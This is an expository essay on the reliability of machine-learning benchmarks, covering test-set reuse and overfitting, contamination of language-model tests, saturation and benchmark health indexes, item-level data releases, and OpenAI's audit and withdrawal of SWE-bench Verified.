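BoolQ's outdated answers are a problem only if people take the score as a measure of what a model knows about the world today. Each of its yes-or-no questions comes with a passage that contains the answer. Jiang and colleagues ran eight models with and without the passages, and seven moved towards the recorded answers when they had the passages. Qwen2.5-7B's TAG, for example, went from 2.7% to −12.2%. The team treats this as outdated text misleading the models. But BoolQ was designed as a reading test, and a model that answers from the passage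 is doing that task correctly.

Even on a test of current facts, expired answers don't change the ranking if they lower every model's score by about the same amount. Test makers can keep answers from expiring by stating the date each question refers to.

Old data is harder to defend in intrusion detection, because detectors are meant to catch current attacks. Goldschmidt and Chudá still find old data useful for comparing new detectors with earlier ones, but they recommend adding newer datasets.

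## What years of reuse do to a fixed test set

The images in MNIST and ImageNet date more slowly than network attacks, but researchers have been testing systems on the same images for many years. *Datasets* quotes a statistics textbook that advises keeping a test set in a "vault" and bringing it out only at the end of the analysis. But researchers often evaluate systems on popular test sets tens of thousands of times and use the results to design their next systems. In theory, this adaptive reuse could quickly ruin a test set, but experiments have found much less damage, at least among systems trained on the same data.

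### How much reuse could inflate a score

A system's score can differ from its true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the whole population the items came from, because the sample of items may happen to suit it. For one system and n items, the chance that the two differ by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). If researchers fix k systems before seeing any scores, the chance that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most k times as large. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from this bound. Setting it equal to δ, the accepted chance that the bound fails, and solving for ε gives

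ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

For ImageNet's 50,000 photographs and a δ of 0.05, the largest error is about 0.6 percentage points with one system, 1.0 with 1,000 systems and 1.3 with a million. The number of systems has little effect on this error because it appears inside a logarithm.

The calculation no longer holds when researchers choose each system after seeing earlier scores. Each score reveals a little about the answer key, and this information accumulates. Blum and Hardt show this with an attack on a test of n yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits k lists of random answers, discards those that score below 50%, and takes a majority vote of the rest on each question. The remaining lists agree with the key slightly more often than chance, by luck, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final list beats 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n), though it would still score about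 50% on new questions.

In the worst case, the error grows like √(k/n). With 1,000 systems and 50,000 items, that is about 14 points before applying a constant factor, compared with 1 point for systems fixed in advance. The constant is roughly 0.23 for this attack, so the attacker would gain about 3 points. The difference in growth matters more, because four times as many submissions would double the attacker's gain but barely change the error for systems fixed in advance.

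Researchers can mislead themselves in a similar way without deliberately attacking a test set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated analyst with 10,000 training items and 10,000 test items. Each item had 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The analyst kept the measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the same test items.

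Both papers propose preventing this by revealing less about the test data. Dwork and colleagues' method compares a system's results on the training and test data. If they are close, the analyst sees only the training result. Otherwise the analyst sees the test result with random noise added, but only a limited number of times. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. The possible error then depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm.

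Blum and Hardt tried their attack on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 labels. It greatly inflated scores under the scoring method used by Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, but had little effect under the Ladder. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on judging the quality of photographs. The two methods produced nearly the same ranking, because the competitors had done little overfitting (adapting their systems to quirks of the test items).

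### New photographs for old tests

The most direct way to look for overfitting is to build a second test set and run old systems on it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes. For ImageNet, they searched Flickr for photographs from about the same period as the originals, hired online workers to check them with instructions close to the original ones, and kept 10,000. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new pictures from the larger collection that the originals came from, and two of the researchers labelled them.

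They then scored systems from about a decade of research. Some of the results, in percent correct:

| System | Original test | New test | Rank on original test | Rank on new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best system | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet: NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
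| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Every system scored lower on the new test images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop was equal to about five years of progress, but the systems' ranking barely changed.

Chance can't explain drops this large, since the margin of error on the new tests was only about 1 point. The remaining explanations are overfitting to the old test sets and a difference between the old and new pictures. The newest systems lost the least. If overfitting were the main cause, they should have lost the most, because their developers had seen the most earlier scores. An extra point on the original test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

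This argument is a little weaker than it looks, because a system with few errors would tend to lose fewer points anyway. The best CIFAR-10 system's error rate almost tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the much less accurate random-features system's didn't quite double, from 14.4% to 26.9%. The nearly unchanged ranking of the systems is firmer evidence. Recht and colleagues also point out that reuse might have raised every system's score by about the same amount, which their experiment could not detect.

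Their preferred explanation is that the new photographs were slightly harder. To test this, they made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs. The versions differed in how many workers had agreed that a photograph showed the given class, and they removed any wrong labels they found.

| How the team chose photographs | Average share of workers who agreed | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
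|---|---|---|
| To match the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% agreement | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

A seemingly minor choice about which correctly labelled photographs to include moved the average score by 14 points. That is about the gap between the weakest and strongest neural networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and similar ones. But agreement among workers doesn't capture everything that makes a photograph hard. Workers agreed on 71% of the original photographs on average, very close to the figure for the version with the largest drop.

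### The lost MNIST digits

A cleaner experiment would use items from the original collection that nobody had tested on. MNIST's creators had prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed them from the government collection behind MNIST, refining their image processing until their versions of the known training digits almost exactly matched the originals. Because the lost digits came from the same selection process as the published ones, there was much less risk that they were harder.

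LeNet-5, a neural network from the 1990s, misread 0.82% of the published test digits and 1.08% of the recovered ones. Other methods also did slightly worse on the recovered digits, but the difference was usually within the margin of error. For two older methods, the settings that worked best on the published digits also worked best on the recovered ones. For a simple neural network, the best size differed between the two sets, but the competing sizes performed so similarly that the choice made little difference.

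Even the small gap may not come from reuse. LeNet-5 is about as old as MNIST, so its design can't have benefited from the decades of testing that followed. Its developers may have tuned it to the published digits early on, or those 10,000 digits may be slightly easier than the rest.

### Kaggle's hidden scores

Kaggle competitions allow the same check on many kinds of data. Kaggle usually splits a test set at random into a public and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout the contest, but the private scores decide the winner. A system that had adapted to the public items should therefore do worse on the private ones.

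Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private leaderboard scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They found little or no sign of overfitting in most of them. The best submissions sometimes had a small gap between the two scores, typically less than 1 percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had an obvious cause. For example, one competition on brain recordings had divided its data by person instead of at random, and another had only 500 test items.

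These results cover a much wider range of data and methods than the image studies. But competitors know that the private items will decide the winner, which gives them a reason to avoid overfitting to the public scores. Kaggle also limits how often they can submit. A researcher with a downloaded copy of ImageNet's test labels faces neither constraint.

### Why the worst case hasn't happened

One possible explanation is that researchers already behave somewhat like the Ladder. If they use a test only to check whether a new system clearly beats the previous best, they learn little about the individual items. *Datasets* calls this the leaderboard principle and attributes it partly to publication habits, since methods that don't beat the record are hard to publish. This can't be the full explanation, because researchers see all of their own scores, including those they never publish.

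Another explanation is that systems tend to make the same mistakes. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet systems. An average pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the photographs, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes had been independent. All 66 systems got the same 27.8% of the photographs right and the same 4.7% wrong. Testing a thousand systems this similar is more like testing a much smaller number of distinct ones, so there are fewer chances for a lucky score.

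Mania and colleagues calculated how many systems researchers could test on ImageNet while keeping each system's score within 1 percentage point of its true accuracy, with 95% confidence for the whole set. The simple formula above gives about 550. An exact calculation for systems with 75.6% accuracy gives 257,397, and accounting for similarity between systems raises that about fourfold. With a stronger assumption about how systems share mistakes, the number reaches 100 million. These figures all apply to systems fixed in advance. The team also proves a better bound for adaptive reuse, but it requires similarity among all the systems researchers might have built, which is hard to check.

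Shared mistakes also make rankings more reliable than scores, as an example from Yadav and Bottou shows. Suppose classifier A misreads 200 of 10,000 digits and classifier B misreads 170. After only 50 experiments on the same test set, A's error rate is uncertain by half a percentage point in either direction, which is too much to distinguish it from B's. But if both classifiers misread the same 160 digits, only the other 50 misread digits help decide which is better. A misreads 40 of those and B misreads 10, and a difference that large is convincing even as one of 4,545 such comparisons. If the test digits are unusually easy, both classifiers benefit and their order stays the same.

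Other researchers have proposed that having many classes helps, or that people can't make full use of scores they saw long ago. Mania and colleagues expect that several of these explanations are right, but the experiments can't yet separate them. Many of the reassuring studies share authors, though Yadav and Bottou reached the same conclusion independently.

### How far a ranking can be trusted

A rebuilt test set resembles the old one by design, so it can't show whether model rankings would hold under a bigger change. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset as large as ImageNet but with different classes and much noisier web images. They trained well-known ImageNet designs on it from scratch, and these ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Each design's improvement over earlier ones was also similar in size to its improvement on ImageNet. This is strong evidence that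 the designs were real advances, and not just good at classifying ImageNet's photographs.

Research on search engines provides similar evidence. TREC, a long-running US government programme for testing search methods, built one of its best-known collections in 1999. Assessors could not read every document, so they judged only those that the search systems of the time ranked highly. Modern neural systems might find relevant documents that nobody had judged, and get no credit for them. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, had assessors judge the unjudged documents that such systems found. Most were irrelevant, and adding the new judgments left the ranking of systems almost unchanged, with a correlation above 0.99. They attribute this stability to the large amount that TREC originally spent on judging documents, so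 cheaper collections may not last as well.

A ranking of methods on an easy task may be stable and still mislead people about harder tasks. In the 1990s, a method called the support vector machine was about as good as neural networks at reading digits, and *Datasets* gives this as one reason why interest in neural networks declined. The clear advantage of neural networks became visible only on later tests such as ImageNet.

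ImageNet's labels also limit what its scores can show. Many of its photographs contain several objects, but the original labels allow only one answer. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels for the test photographs and allowed more than one per picture. Recent systems had improved much less when scored on the new labels than on the original ones. The best systems even predicted the new labels better than the original labels did. For such systems, a higher score on the original labels may partly mean that they have learned the labellers' habits.

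The rebuilt ImageNet test was poorly suited to detecting this, because Recht and colleagues deliberately copied the original labelling procedure. A system that had learned the procedure's quirks would have scored higher on both tests. Volkov and colleagues found many wrong labels, which suggests that the procedure had many such quirks.

### When test items are in the training data

Researchers using ImageNet normally trained on the same photographs and kept the test photographs out of training. Language model developers each collect their own training text, much of it from the web, so test questions can end up in the training data and distort even a model's first score.

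A larger test doesn't reduce this kind of error. Suppose a model can solve 70% of a test's problems and has memorised the answers to a random 20% of them. It gets those 20% right, plus 70% of the remaining 80%, for a score of 76%. With ten times as many problems and the same share memorised, it would still score 76%. Rankings are also less reliable than they were with ImageNet, because one model may have memorised far more of the test than another. Contamination was among the problems with SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench.

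Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write a new test, GSM1k, without help from language models. It has 1,205 school-level word problems similar to GSM8K's in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and in several model families almost every size did worse. The leading models showed little or no drop.

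The team also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's problems. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k, with a correlation of about 0.6. This suggests that some models had partly memorised the test, but that memorisation was not the only cause of the drops. Small drops mean little, because a model that gets 80% right could easily differ by 3 points between two tests of this size by luck.

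So contamination had inflated some GSM8K scores, but the scores were still meaningful because every model could solve many problems it had never seen. Unlike the drops on the rebuilt ImageNet test, these losses varied unevenly between models. A reader using GSM8K alone to compare a model that lost 8 points with one that lost none would have misjudged the gap between them.

GSM1k also can't detect training on the test task, because a model that has practised on many word problems will do well on GSM1k's new ones in the same style.

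### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who co-wrote many of these studies, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", as Quanta Magazine reported in October 2026. The mistake is reusing test sets, which textbooks warn against. In *Datasets*, Hardt and two co-authors argue that reuse worked because researchers mainly needed to know which methods were better, and they could learn this from rankings even when the scores were unreliable. The three co-authors consider a claim such as "the state of the art accuracy for image classification is 95%" scientifically meaningless, because the number depends heavily on which pictures are in the test.

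They also use the falling scores on the rebuilt tests to argue for sharing one dataset. In many sciences, researchers publish their sampling procedure and others collect their own data. If computer vision had worked like that, scores would have varied more between even very careful copies of ImageNet than between most methods, and nobody could have compared results across papers. On this view, a heavily reused test that everyone shares is more useful for comparing methods than fresh tests that each team builds for itself.

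The defence relies on everyone training on the same data, so that a better score usually means a better method. Language models are trained on different data, so a better score can also mean more practice with the kind of question on the test, as Hardt's own work with Dominguez-Olmedo showed. According to Quanta Magazine, Hardt now considers benchmarks fundamentally broken, though still fixable.

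Hardt has proposed, as one repair, giving every model the same preparation before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuning each model on a benchmark's training examples before scoring it on that benchmark. Rankings that had often conflicted across benchmarks then agreed much more closely, as they did in the 2026 comparison of GSM8K and MathQA.

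The procedure restores something like the shared training data of the ImageNet years, but it measures how good a model could become with preparation. Someone choosing a chatbot to use as it is may care more about its score without that preparation. The procedure also requires training the models further, which companies often don't let outsiders do with their best models.

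## When a test can no longer separate the best systems

A leaderboard's ranking is meaningful only if the gaps between scores are larger than chance would produce. The ImageNet systems that kept their ranking on a rebuilt test set had scores spread over more than 25 percentage points, but on many older language tests the best models are within a point or two of each other. Akhtar and colleagues designed their saturation index to measure when such scores are too close to tell apart.

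### How the saturation index works

The index uses the best score on a test (s₁), the fifth-best score (s₅) and the number of items (n). The team chose the fifth-best score because most of the benchmarks they studied had scores for only about five to seven recent, strong models.

The first step is to estimate how far the gap between two scores could vary by luck. The usual formula divides by the number of items, but Akhtar and colleagues replace n with a smaller "effective" number, n^α. They set α to 0.5, which is the same as taking the square root, so 400 items count as 20 and 10,000 items count as 100. The standard error of the gap is then

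SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n^α)

The next step expresses the gap in standard errors, and the last turns the result into a number between 0 and 1:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

S is 1 if the top five models are tied, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows. The team calls saturation very high from 0.9, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01 and very low below that.

Suppose the best model scores 90% on a test of 400 items and the fifth-best scores 88%. The sum in the square brackets is 0.09 + 0.1056 = 0.1956. Dividing by 20 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.099, or 10 percentage points. R is 0.02/0.099 = 0.20, and the index is 0.96. The table repeats the calculation for the same two scores with a larger test or a different α.

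| Items | α | Effective items | R | Index | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.96 | Very high |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.82 | High |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.90 | 0.44 | Moderate |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 4.52 | 0.00 | Very low |

On a benchmark of 10,000 questions, the better model answers 200 more correctly. An ordinary significance test, which uses the real number of questions, would put this gap at 4.5 standard errors, far too large to be luck. With α at 0.5, the index still rates the benchmark as highly saturated.

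Akhtar and colleagues shrink n, the number of test items, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and using the real counts would give the largest tests tiny standard errors. This is a weak reason, because large tests do measure more precisely. A better reason is that scores also vary with things that extra items don't fix, such as the wording of the prompt or the software around the model. For instance, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7% with one set-up and 99.9% with another. But taking the square root of n is a very rough allowance for such effects, and the data give no reason to prefer an exponent of 0.5 to, say, 0.7.

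### How much the setting matters

The team recalculated the index for all 60 of their benchmarks with other settings and compared the results with the default:

| Change from the default | Rank correlation with the default | Benchmarks that stay in the same category |
|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of top five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| α = 0 instead of 0.5 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| α = 1 instead of 0.5 | 0.92 | 18.3% |

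The benchmarks stay in much the same order, but with α at 1 only 11 of the 60 keep their category. Akhtar and colleagues say most of the others move only to a neighbouring category. Three of the five benchmarks they discuss in detail move further. The last column below applies their formula to the same figures with α at 1.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 |
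|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | Below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | Below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | Below 0.001 |

Neither setting of α works well with these categories. The paper treats models as statistically alike if R is 1.96 or less, the usual threshold for 95% confidence. With α at 0.5, R is below 1.96 on all five benchmarks, which would mean that even an 11-point gap on 2,500 questions could be luck. With α at 1, MATH-500 lands in the "low saturation" category even though the best model made 4 mistakes and the fifth-best made 9, a difference that could easily be chance. If five models were equally good and made independent mistakes, the first and fifth would differ by about 1.6 standard errors on average,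 which corresponds to an index of only 0.07.

The index is therefore more useful for ordering benchmarks than for deciding which ones are saturated. The count of 29 highly saturated benchmarks out of 60, 14 of them in the top category, would be quite different with another reasonable choice of α.

### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation. In both, the top models' scores are too close to tell apart, but in stagnation they are stuck below the highest achievable score. Stagnation may end when a new kind of model appears. It may also come from faults in the test, such as the grading errors that held back scores on SWE-bench Verified.

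A test has served its purpose once models have mastered the task, but if they are all stuck at 60%, the test still contains problems worth solving, and replacing it could hide a real weakness.

However, the index doesn't distinguish between the two. The highest possible score on a test is rarely known, because some questions may be ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. The team therefore uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench, a mixed test whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. The paper calls this stagnation in its discussion, but LiveBench still falls in the "very high saturation" category. Some of the 29 benchmarks may also have many unsolved questions left.

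### Which tests saturate

The team then looked for features that saturated benchmarks share. Of the benchmarks released within the previous 24 months, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The average index rose from 0.51 in the youngest group to 0.52 in the middle group and 0.60 in the oldest.

This trend is not statistically significant. With 60 benchmarks in three age groups, a gap of 12 percentage points is only two or three benchmarks. Still, age had one of the most consistent effects in a regression that included the benchmarks' other features, so the trend may well be real. It may even be stronger than it looks, because the team mostly selected benchmarks that developers still reported and that had current leaderboards. Old tests that companies dropped after their models reached the ceiling would often be missing.

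Size was the other consistent predictor, with larger tests tending to be less saturated. This is partly a result of how the index is calculated. In the example above, going from 400 to 10,000 items lowered the index from 0.96 to 0.82 with no change in the scores. Adding items is still sensible advice for test makers, but the regression is weak evidence for it.

More heavily cited benchmarks were also more saturated, but the link was no longer significant once the team controlled for age (correlation 0.22, p = 0.12). How often a benchmark appeared in companies' technical reports made almost no difference to saturation. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate link with citations, and citations are a poor measure of how often people run a test.

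Akhtar and colleagues suggest that old tests saturate because developers have had longer to see them and optimise for them, but they acknowledge that their data can't show this. A simpler explanation is that people wrote the older tests for weaker models, so today's models would do well on them even if nobody had tuned a system to them. If exposure is the cause, fresh questions of the same difficulty should lower the scores and separate the models again, but if models have simply improved, only harder questions will help.

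### Whether secrecy or expert writing helps

The paper also rejects the idea that public tests saturate faster than private ones, but four private benchmarks are far too few to support that conclusion. If half of all public tests were saturated but only a quarter of private ones were, keeping tests private would have a large benefit. Yet in a random sample of four private tests, two or more would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and private tests would look no better than public ones.

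Keeping test questions private is meant to prevent leaks, but it can't stop models from getting better at the task. Finding that private tests are saturated is therefore not a reason to publish their questions.

Several other features made no clear difference once the team took age into account. Tests with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual tests looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Tests with documented faults, such as wrong answers or leaked items, were more saturated, but they were also about 20 months older, so they had had more time both to become saturated and to attract critics.

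Expert-written benchmarks seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, as examples that remained unsaturated. The ARC-AGI example is already out of date. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed five models tied at 98.5% on the original ARC-AGI, which gives an index of exactly 1. The same five scored between 91% and 96% on its successor.

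BIG-Bench Hard is also a doubtful case. Zhu and colleagues found that models averaged about 90% on it, with stronger models given more weight. That doesn't strictly contradict the saturation index, since a large test can separate models even at 90%, but it leaves little room for higher scores. The next generation of models may saturate a benchmark that is unsaturated today, so having experts write the questions could delay saturation without preventing it.

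### The Benchmark Health Index

Zhu and colleagues used the technical reports they surveyed to build a broader measure, the Benchmark Health Index, which scores 158 benchmarks on three components, each between 0 and 1.

Discrimination measures how well a test separates models. It combines the width of the middle 80% of scores with the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the range between the best and worst scores.

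Anti-saturation measures how far models are from a perfect score. Four fifths of the measure is the current average distance from 100%, with stronger models counting for more. The other fifth is a forecast of that distance in 30 days if the recent trend continues.

Impact is the square root of the share of models that report a score on the benchmark, again with stronger models counting for more. The team measures a model's strength by how often it beats other models on all the other benchmarks, so that a benchmark can't influence its own rating.

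A statistical procedure then sets the weights. It gives more weight to components that vary a lot between benchmarks and overlap little with the other two. The result is close to a simple average:

Health = 0.326 × discrimination + 0.357 × anti-saturation + 0.316 × impact

| Benchmark | Discrimination | Anti-saturation | Impact | Health | Rank of 158 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 1 |
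| GPQA Diamond | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 16 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 57 |
| LiveBench | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 114 |
| MATH-500 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 137 |
| GSM8K | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 140 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 141 |

Both indexes rate MATH-500 poorly and Humanity's Last Exam better, but they differ on GPQA Diamond. Akhtar and colleagues list top-five scores from 82.9% to 87.7%, which by their formula gives an index of about 0.80, or high saturation. The health index ranks GPQA Diamond near the top, partly because it compares all 74 models that reported a score, including much weaker ones. Both results could be right, because a team with a mid-range model can learn something from GPQA Diamond even if the leading companies can't.

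Including impact in this index is harder to justify. Researchers keep using old tests largely because everyone else does, and the index counts that use as a sign of health. AIME 2025 ranks 16th although models average close to 90% on it. If it had the same impact score as the little-reported HumanEval, it would rank about 95th. Zhu and colleagues say that popularity can outlast a test's usefulness and that showing the three components separately helps expose this. The first two components are more informative than the total for judging whether a test is stale.

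The health index also ignores the number of items in a test. It counts two scores as different if the gap is large compared with the spread of all scores, even if the test is so small that the gap could be due to chance. And because it measures distance from 100%, it counts errors in the answer key as room for improvement.

To check the index, Zhu and colleagues compared seven benchmarks widely seen as saturated with five that leading companies still use. The first group averaged 0.225 on the index and the second 0.605. But the team chose the second group partly because those benchmarks still appear in recent reports, which the index's impact component also measures. They describe the comparison only as a check that the results look plausible.

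The rankings are fairly stable. When the team added 16 models in June 2026, the order of the benchmarks present in both versions barely changed, with a correlation of 0.98. The top of the ranking changed more, and three of the original top ten dropped out.

### What item-level results would add

Both indexes use total scores, which don't show how much two models' mistakes overlap. A small lead is much more convincing when the mistakes overlap, as with the digit classifiers in Yadav and Bottou's example. In the 400-item example, a lead of eight questions could easily be luck if the models' mistakes are unrelated. But if the weaker model misses the same 40 questions as the stronger one, plus eight more, a result that one-sided would happen by luck less than 1% of the time. The saturation index assumes that mistakes are unrelated, so it probably overstates how hard the top models are to separate.

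To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know which questions each model got right. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that anyone who publishes a benchmark score should also publish each question, the model's answer, the score for that answer and the test conditions. To show that this is practical, the paper's authors built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

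They used it to calculate two standard measures from educational testing. An item's difficulty is the average score that models get on it. Its discrimination is the correlation between a model's score on that item and its total on all the others. If the correlation is negative, models that do well on the rest of the test tend to score lower on this item, which is a reason to check the answer key.

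They applied both measures to 567 MMLU questions, using 66 models from before November 2023, and to 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, using 72 models from after June 2024. One MMLU question had a discrimination of 0.84, while two others had values near zero or negative. A smaller share of MMLU-Pro questions were weak in this way, as its makers had intended, though some remained despite expert review. Many MMLU-Pro questions were also so easy for the newer models that they no longer helped to tell those models apart. The comparison between the tests is only approximate because the two sets of models were different.

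Item-level results can also show that a test measures the wrong thing. In one task from bAbI, a collection of simple reading puzzles, a model reads that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and has to say what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the puzzles by which models tended to get them right. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. If the task measured only deduction, the answer shouldn't matter. Some models apparently tend to name particular animals, perhaps because people are often afraid of wolves, and a total score would hide this.

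One objection is that publishing questions and answers makes contamination worse. The paper replies that developers could use a standard archive to filter test questions out of their training data, and that test makers could delay releases or restrict access. Filtering helps only if developers want to do it, so delayed or restricted release is the more convincing answer. A table showing which question numbers each model got right or wrong would be enough to compare two models with similar scores, without publishing the questions. Finding out why a question is faulty would still require its text.

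The other objection is that publishing models' answers takes extra work. Evaluators have already generated the answers by the time they report a score, so publishing them mostly means converting and uploading files, though the paper concedes that maintaining a shared archive takes more sustained effort. Companies may also be reluctant to publish a model's individual mistakes, especially if the results show that its lead over a rival comes from a handful of questions.

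## The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a test of how well AI systems fix software, in August 2024. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the test and asked other companies to do the same. It recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation five months later. Both decisions are unusually well documented because OpenAI had engineers check individual tasks each time and published the totals.

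### How a task is built and graded

Verified is a subset of SWE-bench, which takes its tasks from real software projects. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, often made in response to an issue, which is a user's bug report or feature request. The researchers kept accepted pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the rest of the change, and kept a task only if at least one test failed without it and passed with it. This left 2,294 tasks.

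A model gets the text of the issue, about 195 words on average, and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix, about 438,000 lines. It has to edit the code without seeing the tests. Testers then run two groups of tests. Tests in the first group failed before the original fix, so passing them suggests the problem is gone. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the original fix, so passing them again suggests nothing else has broken. A model solves the task only if every test in both groups passes. In 2023 the best model in the study, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

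This design's weak point is that programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, often after a long discussion that isn't in the issue. In one task, a user reports that a function ignores a setting called "copy". To pass, a solution must produce a warning with the exact wording the project's programmers agreed on in a conversation that is not shown to the model.

### Choosing the 500 tasks

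OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. The company worked with SWE-bench's creators and 93 Python developers, who reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. A single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to remove the task.

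Reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague descriptions. In total, 68.3% failed the review. OpenAI built a set of 500 from the roughly 540 remaining tasks, keeping as many of the hardest as possible and picking the rest at random.

GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% of the original SWE-bench. Verified had fewer long tasks, which explains part of the rise. But systems also did better on tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

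OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably already seen the tasks. Companies adopted the test anyway, and a Verified score became a standard figure in announcements of leading models. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that the scores also spread to sales presentations and companies' plans for adopting AI tools. It cites a survey of 100 chief information officers which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

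### The audit of February 2026

Progress had slowed by early 2026, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test, and published its answer on February 23 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The company picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers judged 82 of the tasks (59.4%) so flawed that they would be extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or person.

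In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow, requiring a detail the description did not mention. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called "get_annotation". That name isn't in the description, so a solution that gives the function another name fails. In 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests were too wide, checking for features that weren't in the description. In one case the original pull request had fixed three issues and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one. The other seven tasks had assorted problems.

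The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full set. If no model could solve any of them fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record of 80.9%. A model with the record score fails about 95 tasks. If those included all 82 flawed ones, only 13 or 14 failures would be due to the model rather than the tasks.

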